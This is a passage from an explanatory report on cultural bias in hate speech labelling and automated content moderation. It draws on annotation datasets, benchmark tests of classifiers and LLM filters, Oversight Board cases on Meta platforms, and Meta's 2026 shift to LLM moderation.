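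Moral values also predicted the ratings. People who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, and those who scored one point above it on purity rated them 0.05 points more offensive. Differences in care and purity statistically accounted for part of the gap between regions. These effects are small, but the purity result is more trustworthy than most because it compares people with others in their own country, so it doesn't depend on the purity scale working the same way everywhere.

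In the same analysis, a rater's country was a weak predictor of their ratings. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5 per cent of the variation, countries for 2.9 per cent and regions for 0.7 per cent. Small average differences can still reverse the majority verdict on a particular comment. One comment complained about transgender athletes and blamed feminism. Most raters in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries found it offensive, but most in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa and the two Asian regions did not. The split was not between Western and non-Western regions. Comments that mentioned social groups, such as Muslims or transgender people, divided the regions most.

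Two other datasets are narrower and label posts only as hate speech or not. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) built CREHate for *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, and Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) built *Multi3Hate* from memes, which combine a picture with a caption. In both, at least five people from each country judged every item, and the majority decided that country's label.

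| | CREHate | Multi3Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 1,580 English posts | 300 memes, each in five languages |
| Countries | Australia, UK, Singapore, US, South Africa | US, Germany, Mexico, India, China |
| Items on which all five countries agree | 56.2% | 44% |
| Average agreement between two countries | 78.8% | 74% |
| Highest pair | Australia and UK, 83.7% | US and Germany, 78% |
| Lowest pair | Singapore and South Africa, 74.0% | US and India, 67% |
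| Agreement between two random mixed panels | 81% | 79% |

The last row gives a baseline for the others. Both teams pooled the raters from all countries, drew random panels of five and compared their verdicts. Even these mixed panels disagreed on about a fifth of the items, because people differ. Nationality lowered agreement by a further 2 points on average in CREHate and 5 in Multi3Hate, and by 7 and 12 points for the most distant pairs. Culture therefore affects hate speech labels, but a headline such as "countries agree on only 56 per cent of posts" greatly exaggerates the effect.

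On some topics the gap is much wider. American and Chinese panels agreed on only 42 per cent of the memes about transgender people, less than the 50 per cent expected from coin tosses, although these memes used only three different pictures. Bui and colleagues asked seven people with ties to both India and the United States to explain why the two countries' labels differed. About 85 per cent of the explanations concerned culture, such as social norms or stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries. Translation errors made up 5 per cent.

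### How a majority label hides a region

Most datasets keep only the label that the majority of raters chose. Suppose that 20 per cent of people in region A and 80 per cent in region B find a phrase offensive, and that 80 per cent of the raters come from A. Overall, 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 80 = 32 per cent of raters find the phrase offensive, so it gets the label "acceptable". A classifier that fits the labels perfectly will then leave up a phrase that four out of five people in B find offensive. The usual accuracy test won't reveal the problem, because the same pool of raters labels the test posts and the classifier scores 100 per cent.

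Recruiting more raters from B only shifts the error to A. Once B's raters make up more than half the pool, the label flips, and the platform removes a phrase that four out of five people in A think is fine. Training a model on the pooled share instead of the majority label doesn't help much, because a score of 0.32 describes neither region. The platform would have to keep the two regions' answers separate and then decide whose standard applies to a given post.

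With real panels, the label also depends on chance. If five people drawn at random from the pool judge the phrase, a majority will call it offensive about 19 per cent of the time, so the same phrase can get different labels in different posts.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined where raters disagree in HateXplain, an established hate speech dataset. It found that 42.6 per cent of the disagreement was over whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, which is a judgement of severity. Models trained on the data were over 22 percentage points less accurate on disputed posts than on undisputed ones. A model's high overall accuracy can therefore come mainly from posts on which raters agree.

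It's often unclear which region most annotators in a real pool come from. Lee and colleagues list seven earlier datasets whose posts come mostly, or probably mostly, from American users, and six of the seven don't give the annotators' country. Davani and colleagues note that crowd workers come disproportionately from the Global South. They found that Perspective API's scores matched Latin American and Arab raters best and raters from Oceania and the East Asian group worst. This pattern, which doesn't look like a Western default, may reflect who did the labelling, or just that Perspective tends to give high scores, as the Latin American and Arab raters do.

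### Five ways to misread a post

A reclaimed slur, like the teenager's greeting, is a word that its targets have adopted to express pride or affection. A classifier trained mainly on abusive posts containing the word treats it as a sign of abuse, however it is used. The text alone may not show whether the word is meant as abuse, because the same sentence can be friendly from one speaker and hostile from another.

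Religious terms can cause false alarms even in posts that contain no slurs. If many training posts that contain "Muslim" are abusive, the word raises a post's score, and a post saying "my Muslim neighbours invited us to break the fast" may be wrongly flagged. In an extreme example from Hartmann and colleagues, Google's moderation service labelled 385 of 400 test sentences about Jewish people toxic, although half of them were acceptable.

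Coded language causes the opposite error, because it leaves out the words that classifiers react to. One meme in Multi3Hate has a caption about arriving just in time for New Year in Cologne. Only the German panel called it hate speech. Hundreds of sexual offences were recorded in the city on New Year's Eve 2015, which set off a bitter dispute about refugees, and a reader who doesn't know this would see only a remark about travel.

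Readers may understand every word of a sarcastic post and still disagree about what the writer meant. A British post in CREHate asks whether gay people have cards and whether the cards are sparkly, which could be mockery or a harmless joke. Lee and colleagues examined 400 posts on which annotators from different countries disagreed, and sarcasm was the most common reason they found for the disagreement. Two of the researchers assigned the reasons, so the ranking depends on how they read the posts.

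Automated moderation can penalize a post for its dialect even when the content is harmless. In African American English, "she be working late" means she usually works late. Earlier research cited by Hartmann and colleagues found that features of this dialect correlate more strongly with hate speech than features of white-aligned English do. A classifier trained on data with this correlation could learn to treat the dialect's grammar as a sign of hate speech.

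### Tests of commercial classifiers

Hartmann and colleagues sent over five million queries to five commercial services between March and August 2024. The table shows results for two of their four datasets. The hate in the first is explicit. The second, drawn from real social media posts, contains more implicit hate, which relies on stereotypes or hints instead of slurs.

| Service | Acceptable posts flagged, explicit set (%) | Hateful posts missed, explicit set (%) | Acceptable posts flagged, implicit set (%) | Hateful posts missed, implicit set (%) |
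|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5 | 8.1 | 12.9 | 25.1 |
| Google | 58.4 | 1.8 | 50.3 | 22.4 |
| Microsoft | 20.4 | 28.1 | 32.0 | 42.0 |
| OpenAI | 17.1 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 53.4 |
| Perspective API | 3.3 | 20.9 | 21.8 | 55.0 |

Every service missed a larger share of implicit hate than of explicit hate. Google had a low miss rate on explicit hate, but it also flagged more than half of the acceptable comments. The services tended to flag too many posts about Black and LGBTQIA+ people and often missed hate against disabled people.

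Some of these errors come from the threshold. On a third dataset, also of implicit hate, Perspective API missed 75 per cent of the hateful sentences. Yet in random pairs of one hateful and one acceptable sentence, it gave the hateful one the higher score 83 per cent of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful sentences. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that providers give customers better guidance on setting the threshold.

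The test sets were half hateful and half acceptable, so the error rates look milder than they would be in use. Suppose 1 per cent of 10,000 posts are hateful and Perspective's error rates on explicit comments apply. Perspective would catch 79 of the 100 hateful posts and flag 327 of the 9,900 acceptable ones, so four out of five flagged posts would be acceptable. Everyday posts are probably easier to judge than test posts, so the real proportion of acceptable posts among those flagged may be lower, but a platform that removes everything its classifier flags is still likely to remove a lot of legitimate speech.

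### Tests of LLM moderators and safety filters

LLMs do better than older tools in several tests. GPT-4, the most accurate of the five models that Lee and colleagues tried on CREHate, matched a country's label 78.2 per cent of the time on average, almost as often as another country's human panel did. LLMs can also pick up moral content that people overlook. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) compared Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick with nearly 700 annotators of tweets, news and Reddit comments. The models missed 19.4 per cent of the moral content and the annotators missed 52.7 per cent, though the models raised more false alarms (16.1 against 10.1 per cent). The study didn't compare cultures, so a model this sensitive could still apply one society's standards.

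GPT-4's accuracy on CREHate varied with the raters' country. It agreed with American labels 80.6 per cent of the time and with Singaporean labels 74.7 per cent. American raters agreed more with one another, which makes their labels easier to match, but this doesn't explain the whole gap. Even on posts where a country's raters were unanimous, GPT-4 matched the American labels more often (95.3 per cent) than the Singaporean ones (87.1 per cent). Cultural prompting didn't help. When GPT-4 was asked whether a post was hateful "in Singapore", its agreement with Singaporean labels fell slightly, to 73.3 per cent.

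Bui and colleagues found the same tilt in models that process images. They tested five models on memes, in 50 combinations of model, language and input, and in 42 the output was closest to the American labels. Using Hindi or Mandarin for the memes and the prompt didn't remove the tilt. As in the tests of moral values, language was a poor substitute for culture. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

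Chatbots use safety filters that do a similar job, classifying requests and answers as safe or harmful. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models as filters in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, using material that native speakers had written or checked. Filters scored higher the more reliably they ranked harmful items above safe ones, up to a maximum of 100. Average scores were 5 to 6 points lower in the local languages than in English, and Tamil and Burmese were the hardest. GPT-4o, a general LLM, did better on requests than purpose-built filters such as Meta's LlamaGuard 3 (84.9 against 80.2 for the 8B version), but LlamaGuard did slightly better on answers.

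Culture seems to affect scores far more than language does in this benchmark, partly because of how the scores are calculated. In English, GPT-4o scored 94.9 on general safety topics but 65.2 on requests for content that promotes something people in a particular country shouldn't do. Raters judged many of these requests only "sensitive", which counts as safe in this test, and scores tend to fall when a test set contains fewer harmful items. On cultural requests that native speakers wrote in equal numbers of safe and harmful versions, GPT-4o scored 98.9.

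The filters handled clear cases well. The "sensitive" category exists because the human raters disagreed, for example about whether criticism of Thailand's royal family was safe. A filter can also miss a stereotype that locals would notice at once. In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) describe a request that leading filters let through even though it assumed all Indonesians are Muslim. Their own largest filter was trained on regional material, and its scores varied by less than a point between the region's languages, so the language gap isn't inevitable.

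Automated systems still have difficulty judging reclaimed slurs. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general LLMs, four models built for moderation, and Perspective API, which is being retired. The test used 300 posts containing the n-word, a slur for gay people or a slur for women. The posts come from the dataset behind *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), in which at least five members of the relevant community judged each post. Agreement between the systems and these raters ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most LLMs improved on Perspective API's low score. Results were worst for the n-word, on which nearly every system did worse than chance.

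About 59 per cent of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that called every post reclaimed would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, after receiving extra definitions. WildGuard, a filter designed for requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use.

The comparison puts the models at a slight disadvantage, because the raters had to assume that the author belonged to the group, while the basic prompt gave the models no context beyond the task. This disadvantage is realistic, since a platform often doesn't know who the author is either. The general LLMs were also much less capable than those of late 2026, and newer ones may do better.

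Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use improved four systems and made two worse. The models' explanations repeated the wording of the definitions whichever verdict they gave, so a fluent explanation is weak evidence that a model has understood the post. For Google's ShieldGemma, the researchers added a sentence stating that reclaimed language doesn't break the policy. Its average estimated probability that a post broke the policy fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the added sentence would protect more reclaimed uses but also let through some more abuse. LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard did not accept such instructions in this test, so platforms that use them have no quick way to correct the error.

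The choice of model can matter as much as the policy. *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026) tested eight open LLMs on online comments from Singapore in English, Chinese and Malay. The best matched human-checked labels 95 per cent of the time, yet agreement between models reached a kappa of only about 0.42. A platform that switched models could remove a substantially different set of posts under the same written rules.

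## Wrongful removals and missed harms on real platforms

Tests like these use posts researchers chose. On a real platform, outsiders seldom learn which posts a system removed or missed, or why. Most well-documented cases concern Facebook and Instagram, because their owner, Meta, set up an Oversight Board of outside experts that reviews some of Meta's decisions and publishes the reasons for its rulings. The Board picks cases that raise wider issues, so its rulings can show how an error happened but not how common such errors are.

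### A cancer awareness post in Brazil

In October 2020, an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink picture with eight photographs of breast cancer symptoms and short descriptions in Portuguese. October is the month of a breast cancer campaign popular in Brazil. Five of the photographs showed uncovered nipples, and a classifier trained to detect nudity removed the post. Facebook's rules, which also apply on Instagram, expressly allow nudity for breast cancer awareness. According to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, the software failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese at the top of the image.

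The user appealed to Meta, but possibly no person looked at the post. The Board selected the case on 1 December 2020, according to Meta's *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity*. Meta then restored the post and asked the Board to drop the case because there was nothing left to dispute. The Board refused and ruled against the removal in January 2021, pointing out that the post had been missing for the rest of the campaign month, which no later correction could undo. This harmed the user, but nobody knows whether any reader missed a symptom as a result.

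The main cause of the wrongful removal was automation without a human check. Instagram's guidelines contributed to the problem, because they didn't mention breast cancer awareness and the removal notice cited only them. The role of language is less clear. The Board didn't establish whether the same picture with English text would have stayed up, and it advised getting better at reading text in images generally.

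Meta improved Instagram's recognition of such text in July 2021. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change sent human reviewers 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed, according to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*. Meta was less willing to change its procedures. It declined to guarantee human review of appeals against automated nudity removals, according to a tracking table from the Oversight Board. The Board had also asked for regular audits of a representative sample of automated removals. Meta reported doing these but published no evidence of them.

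### The Arabic word "shaheed"

The next error came from the rule itself, so better software would not have prevented it. Meta keeps a list of dangerous people and organisations, such as terrorist groups, that users may not glorify. Until 2024, it presumed that anyone who called a person on this list "shaheed" was praising them, and it removed the post. Meta told the Oversight Board that the word is usually translated into English as "martyr", which normally has positive connotations.

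People use the Arabic word "shaheed" for someone who died serving their country, in a natural disaster or as a bystander in political violence, and in some Muslim communities it is a personal name. Many other languages have borrowed it. Meta allowed no exception for news, neutral discussion or condemnation, so it could remove a newspaper's post for using the word to report a militant's death. Meta told the Oversight Board that "shaheed" probably accounts for more removals than any other single word or phrase on its platforms.

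Meta had started to reconsider the rule in 2020, but its staff couldn't agree on a new one, and in February 2023 it asked the Board for advice. The Board had almost finished when Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. It delayed its opinion to check that the advice would still work in the war that followed, and published it in March 2024. The Board recommended removing a post that calls a listed person "shaheed" only if the post breaks another rule or contains one of three signs of violence: a picture of a weapon, a stated intention or call to use or carry one, or a reference to an event on Meta's list, such as a terrorist attack.

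Meta had proposed six signs. It tested the Board's three on a sample of real posts and found that they caught the most potentially harmful content without restricting too much else. In July 2024 it agreed to adopt the change in full, according to Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)*. The old rule comes closer than anything else in the public record to a culturally blind default written as policy, because it applied the associations of an English word to everyone who used an Arabic one. A more accurate classifier would have enforced the old rule more thoroughly and removed more harmless posts.

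The size of the harm is uncertain. The Oversight Board says that millions of users had content unfairly taken down, but doesn't explain how it reached this estimate. Among posts with over 50,000 views, its data team found 19.5 per cent more daily posts containing the word after the change, according to Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse*. People probably could use the word more freely, but news events also affect how often they write it. The figure also leaves out most ordinary users, whose posts rarely reach so many people.

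Another much-quoted figure concerns Facebook's software for detecting terrorist content, which news reports in 2021 said wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic posts 77 per cent of the time. The figure comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked to the press. York and McSherry (2026) call it a "jarring statistic" in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, an article for the digital rights group EFF. It probably means that about 77 of every 100 Arabic posts the software deleted as terrorist content were harmless, since the software can't have deleted three quarters of all harmless Arabic posts. That would still be a dreadful record, but it describes one policy several years ago and can't be compared with error rates that count all posts.

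### Both errors in one conflict

In May 2021, a dispute over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem led to protests, rocket attacks by Hamas and Israeli airstrikes on Gaza. On the Oversight Board's recommendation, Meta hired the consultancy BSR to examine how it had moderated Arabic and Hebrew posts during the crisis. The review, published in September 2022, found wrongful removals and missed violations in both languages, but to different degrees.

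| | Arabic | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for hostile speech in May 2021 | Yes | No |
| Possible violations detected before anyone reported them | Much higher rate | Lower rate |
| Human reviewers | Might not know the dialect of the post | Knew the language and context, but some had just left |
| More pronounced error | Wrongful removals, even after adjusting for population | Missed violations |

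BSR thought the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. Palestinian Arabic is less common, and the training labels came from reviewers who sometimes misunderstood it, so the classifiers would have learned the reviewers' mistakes. Hebrew is more standardised and most of its speakers live in Israel, so a Hebrew reviewer usually understands what a post refers to. But Meta lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contractors in the weeks before the crisis, and on peak days it had up to ten times the usual number of cases in the region.

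Meta's written policy also contributed. As an American company, Meta has to follow US law on terrorist organisations, and the official lists focus disproportionately on people and groups that identify as Muslim. Hamas is on them and also governed Gaza. Meta's policy had no exception for praising a listed group for something it did as a government, so Palestinians couldn't share some kinds of political opinion that Israelis could. Violations of this policy carried especially heavy penalties. When Meta wrongly removed a post, it also gave the author a "strike", which could make the account harder to find and remained unless the author appealed.

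An employee of an outside contractor made the best-known error of that month. While copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, the employee added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. This hid posts with that hashtag from search results. Most people were using it for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, which Israeli police had entered during prayers a few days earlier. BSR blamed a lack of oversight, since nobody at Meta had to approve the contractor's additions.

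BSR found no sign that Meta or its staff meant to treat anyone worse, and called the result unintentional bias. However, its review gives no error rates, partly because nobody knew how many Arabic or Hebrew posts from the region broke the rules. If one language had more violations, some of the difference in removals would be justified. The evidence for bias consists of individual cases, interviews and internal data that BSR considered too unreliable to publish.

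Meta (2022) replied that it had launched a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech since the crisis, but later internal documents suggest that this didn't resolve the problem. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT* reproduces a news report that Meta had no measure of "policy precision" for its enforcement in Hebrew, although Meta says Hebrew-speaking reviewers and auditors check accuracy. According to the same documents, the rules required moderators to remove calls to boycott "Jewish shops" or "Muslim shops" but allowed "boycott Arab stores", so any system that applied them faithfully would treat the groups differently.

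### Copied mistakes and lowered thresholds

Automation can turn one reviewer's misjudgement into hundreds of removals. Meta keeps a database of images that reviewers have found to break its rules, and its software removes matching copies. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes how a reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to this database. Of the 215 users who appealed against the resulting removals, 98 per cent won. Each successful appeal gave Meta the information it needed to correct the error, but the cartoon stayed in the database until the Board took up the case.

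The same paper describes how Meta temporarily lowered the score at which its classifiers removed suspected hate speech, incitement, bullying or graphic violence when war broke out in October 2023. The change applied to posts from Israel and Gaza in all languages. It caught more violations, but also removed a great many harmless posts about the war. One was a video of the aftermath of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. Software removed it and then rejected the user's appeal, both times based on a classifier score. People had chosen the lower threshold, so that decision and the lack of human review are as much to blame as the classifier.

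Appeals could correct more of these errors if authors were able to explain what they meant. On the Board's advice, Meta now lets people do this when it removes their posts as hate speech. In February 2024 it received over seven million such appeals, and eight in ten of the people appealing gave an explanation. Of those who did, a third said the post was a joke and a fifth said it was meant to raise awareness, though some were presumably making excuses.

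### Missed incitement in Myanmar, Sri Lanka and Ethiopia

The worst outcomes linked to moderation involve posts that stayed up. In 2017, more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, fled Myanmar during a campaign of killing and arson by the army. Hatred of them had circulated on Facebook for years. *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, published by APC, an international network of civil society groups, cites a 2018 investigation in which Reuters found at least 1,000 posts in Burmese attacking the Rohingya and other Muslims. APC blames too little investment in people who knew the language and context. Facebook admitted in November 2018 that it hadn't done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence.

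According to APC, the UN found that Facebook had played a "determining role" in spreading hate against the Rohingya. This is narrower than claiming that Facebook caused the expulsion, for which the army was responsible. The hate posts may have increased public support for the army's campaign or recruited people to it, but no one can say how many fewer people would have fled if Facebook had removed the posts.

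Sri Lanka is the clearest example of understaffed moderation. In 2018, anti-Muslim rumours and calls for violence spread on Facebook in Sinhala, the country's main language, while local groups complained that the company ignored their reports. Riots that year reportedly left three people dead, 20 injured and 232 homes destroyed, and the government temporarily blocked Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. A consultancy that Facebook hired to investigate found that the company had "only two resource persons" to review Sinhala content. Facebook apologised in 2020.

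Hiring more speakers of a language won't prevent every missed harm. In India in 2024, investigators submitted 22 test advertisements containing slurs against Muslims and calls to kill them. Meta approved 14, and three more after small changes that left the message intact. Some of the advertisements were in English, the language for which moderation tools are best. APC also cites a 2020 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which reported that the company had been reluctant to apply its hate speech rules to several politicians from India's ruling party. If so, cultural knowledge wouldn't have helped, because the company understood the posts and left them up anyway.

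War broke out in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, in November 2020. Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025), in *Content Moderation in the Global South*, list it alongside Myanmar among the conflicts in which poor moderation at times led to violence, but don't describe how. The most specific account is in a lawsuit against Meta in Kenya. Abrham Meareg says that Facebook posts in 2021 identified his father, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, and incited violence against him. He says that he reported the posts, and that Facebook failed to act before gunmen shot his father dead that November. A Kenyan court ruled in April 2025 that it could hear the case, but did not decide whether his claims were true.

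That allegation would be easier to test than the claims about Myanmar, because it concerns particular posts, dated reports and one victim. It also places the failure at a different stage of moderation. If a relative had already reported the posts, someone or some system would have had to misjudge the reports or leave them waiting, so the lack of a good classifier for Ethiopian languages can't be the whole explanation.

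Platforms also miss harms in richer countries and more widely spoken languages. The Oversight Board's 2024 paper describes a Polish Facebook post that showed a striped curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with text about "curtains that hang themselves" and "spring cleaning". The post urged transgender people to kill themselves, though it didn't name them. The user described themselves as transphobic in their profile. Meta's rules clearly banned the post, but its automated systems failed to detect the coded references, and Meta left the post up until the Board intervened.

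### Moderating four low-resource languages

Famous cases are weak evidence about everyday moderation. Elswah and colleagues at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties organisation, spent 18 months studying everyday moderation in four languages: the Arabic dialects of the Maghreb, Kiswahili (Swahili), Tamil and Quechua. Each has about 10 million to 100 million speakers. The team surveyed 562 frequent social media users and interviewed moderators, company staff, activists and others.

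They found that companies often have moderators from one country review posts from the whole surrounding region, including posts in dialects the moderators don't speak. BSR had only been able to suggest this as a possible cause of the errors in Palestinian Arabic. Some moderators also reviewed English posts from around the world, and were required only to know basic English. The moderators worked long hours for low pay with little psychological support, mostly for four outsourcing firms.

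Platforms also differ in whose standards they apply. Most large companies use one set of rules worldwide, which is simpler and makes it easier to resist governments, but overlooks local meanings. TikTok adapts its rules on cultural matters to each region. This can work against users who are challenging a local norm that violates their rights, although it sounds more respectful. The Tanzanian platform JamiiForums assigns moderators to posts in their native language. Its users seemed satisfied, but Elswah and colleagues doubt that a much larger platform could do the same.

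Many users adapted too, by changing letters, replacing words with emojis or surrounding a risky post with random material to get it past the software. Some Quechua speakers switched from Spanish to Quechua because they had noticed that nobody moderated Quechua. This let them speak freely but presumably left them unprotected from abuse in Quechua. Tamil and Quechua speakers were more likely than the other groups to believe that companies wanted to silence them. Thakur explains in *New CDT research report* that users in North Africa who found the ordinary reporting tools useless organised mass reports instead. Any organised group would then find it easier to exploit platforms that respond to the number of reports.

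For a companion study, *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 experts who build tools to detect harmful content in these languages. A common complaint was that standard methods for preparing text were designed for English. One such method reduces each word to its stem, so that "hitting" becomes "hit". In Swahili, "nitakupiga" means "I will hit you" and "sitakupiga" means "I will not hit you". Reducing both to the stem "piga" removes the difference between a threat and a reassurance. *Think Outside the Data* also reports that companies restrict access to their data, which makes it harder for outside researchers to build better tools.

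The people who answered CDT's survey were frequent users, not a random sample, and they reported what they had experienced and suspected. We can't tell from their answers what share of Tamil or Quechua removals were wrong, and only the companies have the records needed to work that out. But we know from the moderators' accounts that part of the problem was how companies hired people and assigned their work. A more capable AI could relieve that part of the problem or make it worse.

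### Meta's switch to LLMs

On 19 March 2026, Meta announced that it would move much of its content moderation to "more advanced AI systems" over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools are built on LLMs. According to Meta (2026), the tools would replace existing methods only after consistently outperforming them, and people would still make the most critical decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts.

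Meta said that the systems work in languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, "far beyond our previous coverage of around 80 languages". The Oversight Board's co-chairs misstated this as 98 per cent of the languages that people speak online, which would be a far greater achievement because a limited number of large languages reaches most people. A Quechua speaker who also knows Spanish may count as covered. It is also unclear how much coverage has grown, since one figure is a share of people and the other is a number of languages, and the old 80 may already have reached most users. With roughly six billion people online, the missing 2 per cent would be about 120 million people.

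A moderation system can also cover a language but perform poorly in it. The safety filters that Tasawong and colleagues tested could process Tamil and Burmese, but did worst in them. Meta reports some impressive early results, such as finding twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes, but its announcement doesn't list the languages covered or give results for any of them. Meta also says that the systems can adapt to regional slang and code words, but gives no evidence. The 98 per cent figure therefore describes only where the systems can operate, and outsiders can't check it.

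By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to an Axios report summarised in Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* relays a similar account from the *Financial Times*, but there the 90 per cent refers to review requests for some types of content, not to staff. Meta also cut about 8,000 jobs that spring, a tenth of its workforce, as The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) reports. APC says that some of those jobs were in the teams responsible for safety on Meta's platforms.

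The Decoder adds that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. It also reports that Meta trains the models on past decisions by human reviewers. If some of those reviewers didn't know Palestinian Arabic, the new system could learn the same mistakes BSR suspected in the old one, though LLMs may well understand dialects better than older classifiers did.

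### Staff warnings and Meta's figures

On 25 November 2026, *The Guardian* reported that Meta employees were alarmed by the company's AI systems, which they said miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. They described "skeleton teams", some with about half their former staff. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes one employee who said that even people who know someone at Meta now struggle to reach anybody able to help with a complicated case. These accounts are anonymous, include no counts, and come from employees who have watched colleagues lose their jobs, but those employees also see errors that the public doesn't.

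Meta answered that in its latest tests the systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than humans on average when enforcing its rules, and found 10 per cent more actual violations. It had given the *Financial Times* the same two figures months earlier. Both figures are relative. The systems would make 87 mistakes where human reviewers would make 100, but Meta hasn't said out of how many decisions. It also hasn't said who decided which answers were correct, or whether those people knew the dialects and context.

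The staff and the company could both be right, because an average dominated by widely used languages can improve while results in less used ones get worse. The figures also don't rule out a rise in the total number of wrongful removals, since a system that checks many more posts than people could will make more mistakes, even with a somewhat lower error rate.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1 per cent of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Almost any moderation system would look good by this measure, because most posts are harmless and are never flagged. People posted hundreds of billions of items in that quarter, and the reported rate could still mean nearly 200 million wrongful removals for every 200 billion posts. To judge the system, readers would need to know what share of removals were wrong. The report also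 mentions a bug that briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals, but it does not specify which users were affected.

Critics have a striking number of their own. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, according to bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). Per month, that is about six times as many. The timing fits the staff's complaints, but the count isn't an error rate, for several reasons:

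- It has no denominator. Without the total number of accounts that Meta took down, nobody can tell whether mistakes became more common or enforcement increased overall.
- It depends on who reports. If more people hear of the group, or if it looks harder, the count rises even when nothing changes at Meta.
- A takedown isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone would have to check each account against Meta's rules.
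- One event can produce many takedowns. A sweep through a network of connected accounts might add dozens to the count because of a single decision.

The true number of wrongful takedowns could also be far higher than 657, since most people who lose an account have never heard of Repro Uncensored. The count is a good reason to investigate, but calculating an error rate would require people who know the language and the rules to judge a random sample of all takedowns from before and after the change, which Meta could arrange but its critics can't.

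### The Oversight Board on LLM moderation

The Board is hopeful about LLMs despite its record of overturned decisions. A few days after Meta's March announcement, Board co-chairs Aswad, Carozza and colleagues wrote in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that the plan could reduce wrongful removals, give users better explanations and detect violations on a scale beyond human reviewers. It could also spare those reviewers some of the most disturbing material and improve moderation in low-resource languages. They wrote that all of this depends on Meta's proposals living up to their goals.

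The co-chairs also warn that AI systems still have trouble with sarcasm, humour and coded language, as in the Polish curtain post. LLMs can be biased or produce false information, and they may not keep up with a fast-moving crisis like those of 2021 and 2023. The co-chairs also worry about models that effectively determine what people may say but were not designed around human rights. They asked Meta to run regular audits based on actual performance and to publish test results for different cultures and conflict zones. In its 2024 paper, the Board had already told companies not to judge a model by English benchmarks, or by combined tests that give English too much weight.

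On 1 October 2026, the Oversight Board announced a research project on how companies can use LLMs for moderation while respecting human rights (*Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, 2026). The Board is asking the public for evidence on how LLMs compare with classifiers and human reviewers, how they perform in low-resource languages, when a person should take over a case, and how to audit the systems. The project will lead to a report with guidance for the whole industry. The announcement contains no findings.

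The project has an advantage over all the outside research described here because Meta has given the Board early access to its new system. That access is confidential, so the Board may not be free to publish everything it learns. In 2024 the Board asked Meta to publish how well its classifiers for dangerous organisations perform in different languages or regions. Meta replied that it did not intend to collect and share that data.

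## Advice, politeness and writing help across cultures

Bad advice from a chatbot is harder to notice than a wrongly removed post, because it reads much like good advice and nobody else sees it. The woman who asked about a job in another city got an answer that sounded sensible but left out her duties to her parents. Other users ask a chatbot what someone from another culture meant, or let it finish their sentences, and its defaults can mislead them too.

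### Advice about family duty

Suppose a 35-year-old's parents, both nearly eighty, ask their child to move in with them, and the child asks a chatbot what to do. The chatbot might say that the decision is the child's alone, that guilt is normal, and that home care and regular visits would let everyone stay independent. Or it might say that the parents need their family now, and suggest planning the move and asking siblings to share the costs.

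The first answer assumes that adults normally live apart from their parents and that the family can find and afford a paid carer. It treats guilt as something to get over, although the child may feel guilty because they really owe their parents something. The second assumes that the family decides together, the house has room, the child's job and marriage can survive the move, and the parents are safe to live with.

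Each answer would fail some people in any country. In India, the second may suit many families, but not a woman whose father used to beat her, or parents who would prefer a good nurse to a son who resents caring for them. In Germany, the first would be little use to a daughter who has already decided to move in and wants to know how to keep her job. Knowing the user's country therefore isn't enough. A chatbot could first ask what help the parents need, who else could give it, and what the child wants.

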